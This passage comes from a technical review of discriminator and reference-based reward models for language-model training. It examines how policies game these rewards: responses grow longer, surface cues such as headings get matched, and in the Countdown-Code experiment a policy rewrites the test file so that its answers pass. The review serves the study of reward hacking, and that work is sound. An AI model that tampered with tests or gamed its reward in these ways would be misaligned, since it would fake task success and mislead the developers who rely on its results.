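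*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes several variants that use a language-model judge. The judge can score each response separately, with a reference answer if one exists, or compare the policy's responses with each other. Comparing eight responses in all pairs and both orders takes 56 judgements. Choosing one at random as a pivot and comparing the other seven with it, also in both orders, takes 14.

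The closest alternative to POLAR is probably a language-model judge that is given a reference answer. It can use the same references and needs no discriminative pre-training, though a large judge that writes out its reasoning uses more compute per score than a 7-billion-parameter model that returns one number. Dou and colleagues argue that such judges inherit the biases of the models they are built on, but their experiments don't include one. A fair comparison would give both methods the same policy, prompts and references, and count the compute used for POLAR's pre-training as well as the compute the judge uses per response.

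## Where the reward can be gamed

A discriminator is a learned proxy, so a policy can raise its score without getting closer to the target in any way that matters to the developer. Researchers have measured this in PARED's eight-feature discriminator and in larger ones built from language models. For POLAR, most of the evidence is indirect.

### A frozen discriminator goes stale

Once training has changed the policy, a frozen discriminator has to score responses unlike those it learned from.

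*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* shows the result in two PARED runs. Both started from the same Qwen2.5-3B model after SFT on the demonstrations and used all eight features, including length. One run kept its first discriminator, while the other refitted its own on recent responses.

The frozen discriminator had positive weights on length and on the square of length. If a response grows from 574 to 1,480 tokens, these two terms multiply the estimated odds that it is a demonstration by about 11 for adults and 8 for children. Length also interacts with the other features, so the full effect differs somewhat, but the policy could clearly raise its reward by writing longer responses.

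| | Frozen discriminator | Refitted discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, first 50 steps | 574 tokens | 553 tokens |
| Average length, last 50 steps | 1,480 tokens | 648 tokens |
| Gap from the demonstrations' lengths (adults / children) | about 950 / 990 tokens | about 170 / 130 tokens |
| AUC near the end of training | 0.076 | 0.54 |
| Win rate against the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |

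The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens. The gap in the third row is the average amount by which the policy's response lengths would have to change to match those of the demonstrations. An AUC of 0.076 means the frozen discriminator scored a random policy response above a random demonstration about 92% of the time. SFT alone had won 79.0% of its comparisons with the original model, so training against the frozen discriminator undid much of what SFT had gained.

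The failure probably happened because the policy was already similar to the demonstrations after SFT. A discriminator could barely separate the two at the start (AUC of about 0.52), so it learned its weights from faint differences, and nothing ensured that those weights would give sensible scores to responses nearly three times the usual length. When training started from the original model, where the differences were larger, length did not grow uncontrollably even with a frozen discriminator. This result fits the explanation, but one pair of runs for each starting point can't confirm it.

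Ye and colleagues found the same failure with a discriminator that was a full language model. To compare with GAD, their co-trained method, they fitted a discriminator to the student's responses after SFT, froze it and trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, averaged 329 on the main test set. With a co-trained discriminator, they saw no sign of reward hacking over thousands of steps.

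The co-trained version still drifted a little in length. On the main test set, the five GAD students wrote 13% to 33% more than the teacher, although all five had been within 5% of its average length before training. Students trained by SFT alone stayed within about 3%. Ye and colleagues chose which checkpoint to report partly by whether its response length was acceptable, so these figures may understate the drift in some runs.

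Another remedy besides refitting is to remove the exploited feature. Without length as a feature, PARED's win rate after SFT was 83.7% with the frozen discriminator and 84.6% with the refitted one. When training started from the original model, the win rates were 83.2% and 84.6%. But a developer has to know which feature to remove. PARED's weights are easy to inspect, whereas a discriminator with billions of parameters has no single weight for length.

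In either case, AUC provides a warning that takes little compute. During training, a developer can score fresh target responses alongside the policy's, and investigate if the policy's start to score higher.

### Refitting can forget

A discriminator that trains only on the newest responses can stop giving low scores to faults it used to detect. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that can answer correctly, invent facts or refuse. Suppose it stops inventing facts and starts refusing. The newest batch then contains refusals but no invented facts, so nothing in the discriminator's training keeps the score for invented facts low. The policy can then go back to inventing facts and receive a good reward.

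One remedy is to fill half of each discriminator batch with earlier student responses, each kept with its prompt and the teacher's response. The policy still learns only from fresh responses. In one run of 748 updates without the old responses, the discriminator's accuracy on fresh pairs fell below 50% six times, with a low of 41.4%. With the old responses included, accuracy fell below 50% once, to 46.1%.

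Students trained with Ma and colleagues' method scored modestly higher than those trained with ordinary GAD, by 1.0 to 2.0 points on average across four test sets. A score of 50 means equal to a reference answer. The gain appeared with both students and all three language-model judges, but these comparisons share prompts and reference answers, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would be.

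Using old responses as negatives also distorts the reward. Ma and colleagues prove that the ideal reward is the log ratio of a response's probability under the target to its probability in the mixture that supplied the negatives. In the earlier two-answer example, suppose the policy has reached the target's 80% for answer A, but half of the negatives come from an earlier version that gave A only 50% of the time. A then makes up 65% of the mixture. The ideal reward is 0.21 for A and −0.56 for B, although both should be zero, so the policy moves past its target.

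Choosing which responses to keep therefore involves a trade-off. Ma and colleagues keep only those from about the last 16 steps, so the distortion fades quickly, but so does the record of old faults. VARL samples at random from everything the policy has written, which preserves that record for longer but also prolongs the distortion. PARED permanently gives half of the fitting weight to its initial data, so some push past the target remains throughout training. This could be one reason why PARED moved further from the demonstrations after SFT, though nobody has tested this.

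### Surface cues are easier to match than substance

A discriminator can detect length, headings and stock phrases more easily than sound plotting or correct reasoning. It can therefore reduce its loss quickly by learning the easy cues, and the policy then learns to match them.

In VARL's story-writing task, Damani and colleagues trained one discriminator on whole stories and another on short summaries of them. The whole-story discriminator relied heavily on length. With it, the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training, and the stories won fewer comparisons from the training judge. With the summary discriminator, training was steadier and the judge's reward was higher.

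The swings come from refitting the discriminator on such a simple cue. Suppose human stories average 600 words and the policy's average 400. The discriminator learns to reward length, and the policy's stories grow to 800 words. Over the next refits, the discriminator learns that very long stories now come from the policy, so it starts to reward shorter ones. While this continues, improvements in plot or character have little effect on the score.

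Summaries mostly hide a story's length, but the summarizer is another model that the policy could exploit. A story might earn a better summary by stating its theme or its hero's growth outright, even if this made it worse to read. This risk is an inference, and VARL's main results are somewhat reassuring because the final judge read the stories rather than summaries.

A larger discriminator doesn't solve the problem either. In GAD's tests, pairing a 3-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered the student's score on the main test set from 48.9 to 47.8. Doubling the discriminator's size for a 7-billion-parameter student lowered the score from 50.8 to 50.5. A more capable discriminator may find the easy differences sooner.

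Shrinking those differences first helped more. Ye and colleagues normally give the student one round of SFT on the teacher's responses before the adversarial stage. When they skipped it for the 7-billion-parameter student, the score fell from 50.8 to 49.7. They attribute the drop to the discriminator telling the student's responses from the teacher's too easily. But SFT also tends to copy surface features. A student trained by SFT alone shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the GAD student did, yet GPT-4o scored it lower.

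### What the feature map leaves out

PARED's discriminator receives only eight features of each answer, so it can't penalise an error that those features don't capture. Suppose two answers about a medicine match on all eight features, but one gives the wrong dose and the model that scores helpfulness and harmlessness misses it. Both answers then earn the same reward. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* accepts this limit, since its method aligns a policy only on the properties that the features retain.

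Even a property in the feature map can drift with little change in the AUC. In the refitted PARED run after SFT, the AUC rose only from 0.522 to 0.539, although the policy moved further from the demonstrations on the same eight features. An AUC near 0.5 is therefore poor evidence that the policy has matched its target.

The most important omission in practice is the policy's reasoning. In both of VARL's coding tasks, the feature map removes it and passes on only the finished files. Intern-S1's developers likewise sent POLAR only the final answer. Removing the reasoning makes sense in the bug-fixing task, because the human demonstrations contain none and its presence alone would identify the policy. But the reasoning could then contain false claims, or a plan to exploit the verifier, without directly affecting the discriminator's score.

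Leaving the reasoning unconstrained can also be useful. In one of VARL's arithmetic examples, the policy tries a dozen combinations of three numbers before finding one that works. A discriminator that rewarded reasoning like the demonstrator's might have discouraged that search. The danger of this freedom is an inference, since the VARL experiments measured the finished output.

A developer can add a missing property to the feature map, but each addition gives the policy something else to exploit, as PARED's length feature did. The developer can instead monitor the missing property separately and keep the result out of the reward, so that training doesn't teach the policy to satisfy the monitor.

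### Resemblance without correctness or variety

A response can closely resemble the reference and still be wrong. In Dou and colleagues' published examples, POLAR scored a *Dune* joke with false details above a witty summary that was merely too long. A few examples don't show how often such rankings reinforce wrong responses in training.

The risk of gaming is greatest when correctness depends on a small part of the text. Two solutions to a mathematics problem may share layout, method and wording even though one has a wrong sign. VARL and Intern-S1 address this by using a verifier wherever the answer can be checked. A verifier doesn't help with essays, where an argument can match the reference's structure and tone but rest on a false premise.

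A fixed score can also reduce variety. In the three-answer example, a policy that always gives the target's most common answer can score higher than the target itself. For POLAR, this is a mathematical inference about its pre-training. Dou and colleagues evaluated trained policies on benchmark categories that cover quality but not variety. A developer could check for lost variety by sampling each prompt many times before and after training and comparing the spread of answers. Using several references per prompt would help the discriminator recognise more of the target's behaviour, but a policy could still raise its score by giving the response that scored best on average.

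Co-training counters this by lowering the reward for anything the policy overuses, although a limited model may still lose variety. Ye and colleagues built a toy teacher that picked digits from 0 to 9 and favored several clusters of them. Their student could represent only one cluster. When trained with SFT, the student spread its choices across all ten digits, while with GAD it concentrated on one region it could match well. They consider this an advantage for distillation, since the student avoids answers the teacher would rarely give. A model trained this way to write stories might do one genre well and drop the others.

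### When the target cheats

A model that matches its target policy perfectly also reproduces the target's faults. Damani and colleagues tested a mild case of this with Countdown-Code, an arithmetic task. Each puzzle gives three or four numbers to combine into a specified result. The model receives a solution file to complete and a test file it should not change, then returns both. The training reward runs the returned solution against the returned test, so the model can pass by rewriting the test. A separate "gold" reward uses the original test.

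OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations and cheated in 10% of them. Damani and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on these demonstrations by SFT, then compared several kinds of reinforcement learning on 15,000 puzzles. With the verifier alone, the cheating rate was above 96%, both without a KL penalty and with coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01. With VARL, the cheating rate was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, close to that of a policy trained directly on the gold reward.

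The paper explains that the KL penalty failed because a cheating response can reuse many of the tokens in an honest one, so the two receive similar penalties. The penalties were also very small. If the starting policy cheated 10% of the time, a switch to constant cheating would have a KL divergence of about 2.3. At the highest coefficient, the penalty would be 0.023, while the reward for passing the test is 1. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary settings failed, but a much stronger penalty might have reduced cheating while slowing learning.

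The discriminator behaves differently because its reward for cheating falls as cheating spreads. Suppose it is ideal and its score for a passing response depends only on whether the response cheats. If d is the share of demonstrations that cheat and c is the share of the policy's passing responses that cheat, a cheating response earns d/(d + c) and an honest pass earns (1 − d)/(2 − d − c). Cheating always passes, but at the start an honest attempt passes only 20% of the time, so the average reward for an honest attempt is a fifth of the reward for an honest pass.

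| Demonstrations that cheat | Policy's passes that cheat | Reward for cheating | Reward for an honest pass | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 96% | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 96% | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.19 |

In the first row, cheating gets five times the reward of an honest attempt, so it should spread. In the second, cheating has become so common that an honest attempt gets twice the reward of cheating. The same pattern appeared in training, where cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell back to almost nothing. Damani and colleagues suggest the same cause, that the discriminator began to treat cheating as a sign that a response came from the policy.

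The third row shows why the method might not suppress cheating that is common in the demonstrations. If half of them cheat, a policy that cheats almost every time still gets more reward by cheating than by trying honestly. With a 20% success rate, constant cheating gets the most reward whenever more than a quarter of the demonstrations cheat. Even a policy that could solve every puzzle would end up cheating as often as the demonstrations do, because the method rewards matching them. These predictions come from the simplified model, since the reported experiment used only the 10% rate.

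The same model can't explain why cheating fell as low as 1%. It predicts that about a fifth of passing responses would cheat at 60% accuracy, and that 10% would cheat even at perfect accuracy. Part of the difference may arise because the cheating rate is measured as the gap between the training reward and the gold reward, which doesn't count a response that tampers with the test but also solves the puzzle. The discriminator also trained partly on old responses, so its negatives still included earlier cheating. It may have learned to recognise the policy's particular way of cheating, if that differed from o4-mini's.

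The run was also short. With 128 puzzles per update, one pass through the training set takes about 117 updates. An ideal discriminator would reward cheating again once it became rarer in the policy than in the demonstrations, and a longer run would show whether cheating then returns. Damani and colleagues caution that VARL won't always prevent reward hacking, but they expect it to help when the demonstrations contain desirable behaviour.

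Developers write or collect the demonstrations in advance, so the most direct remedy is to run the original tests on them before training and discard any that cheat. Faults that no test can detect are harder to remove. If a target model consistently flatters users or repeats an outdated medical guideline, a discriminator will score its responses as normal.

### Why VARL multiplies the rewards

VARL multiplies the verifier's reward, which is 0 or 1, by the discriminator's score. The obvious alternative is to add them. Suppose the discriminator gives cheating responses a score of 0 and honest attempts a score of 0.6, whether the honest attempts pass the verifier or fail. Suppose also that honest attempts pass 20% of the time.

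| | Cheating | Honest attempt, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0 | 0.12 |
| Sum | 1 | 0.80 |

Multiplying the reward for passing by the discriminator's score makes honest attempts worthwhile. Adding the two still favours cheating, because the policy keeps the full point for passing even when the discriminator gives the cheating a low score. Adding them can also give a wrong answer up to a full point just for looking right.

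When Damani and colleagues compared the two ways of combining the rewards, the choice made a substantial difference on Countdown-Code but little in bug fixing. They attribute this to a sharp conflict between the rewards on Countdown-Code, where cheating is easy to learn and passes the verifier but is easily detected by the discriminator. In bug fixing, the discriminator score improves steadily as edits get smaller, and small edits can still pass the tests, so either combination encourages small, correct fixes. With multiplication, the developer also doesn't have to choose how much weight to give each reward.

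Multiplying the two signals protects only against faults that at least one of them can detect. In Countdown-Code, the tampering was visible to the discriminator because its input included the test file. A feature map that kept only the solution file would have hidden the tampering. A wrong answer that passes the verifier and also looks like the demonstrations earns the full reward under either rule.

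### How far these results apply to POLAR

POLAR is frozen, and it scores whole responses without a hand-picked feature map. Its reward also lacks the feedback that suppressed cheating in VARL, so a habit that raises the POLAR score is rewarded just as much after the policy has started using it in all its responses.

POLAR should be harder to game than the frozen discriminators in PARED and GAD, for two reasons. Those discriminators learned to separate one policy from one target, while POLAR trained on text from 184 policies, so an unusual response is less likely to fall outside its training data. POLAR also compares each response with a reference for the same prompt, so a policy is less likely to raise its reward by making its responses endlessly longer.

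The policy doesn't see the reference during training, so it can't copy it. It could still learn habits that raise the score against most references. In POLAR's published runs, these might be the headings, caveats and closing offers typical of the four models that wrote the references. Dou and colleagues' results don't separate habits that improve an answer from those that only decorate it, particularly on benchmarks where a language model is the judge.

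Mistakes in the references would affect POLAR differently depending on whether they are random. If 10% of the references contain mistakes that the policy can't predict, answering correctly still matches the reference most of the time. But if all four reference models make the same mistake about a topic, repeating that mistake raises the reward on every prompt about the topic. No published experiment has measured either effect for POLAR.

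Dou and colleagues argue for moving away from preference-based reward models partly because these models are vulnerable to reward hacking, citing Gao and colleagues' work on over-optimisation. The main text of their paper contains no comparable test of POLAR. It reports the trained policies' benchmark results, but not whether quality levelled off or fell while the POLAR score kept rising. All four policies improved on average, so any gaming in those runs did not cancel the gains. The results don't show what would happen with longer training or a weaker KL penalty.

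Another laboratory could use the released weights to test whether a policy can game POLAR. It could train a policy against POLAR under several KL penalties, save checkpoints, and ask people to compare the checkpoints' answers without knowing which came first. It could also have the reference models answer the same prompts again and score those answers with POLAR. If the policy began to outscore the reference models while people saw no improvement, or preferred its earlier answers, POLAR would have the same problem that PARED's AUC exposed.
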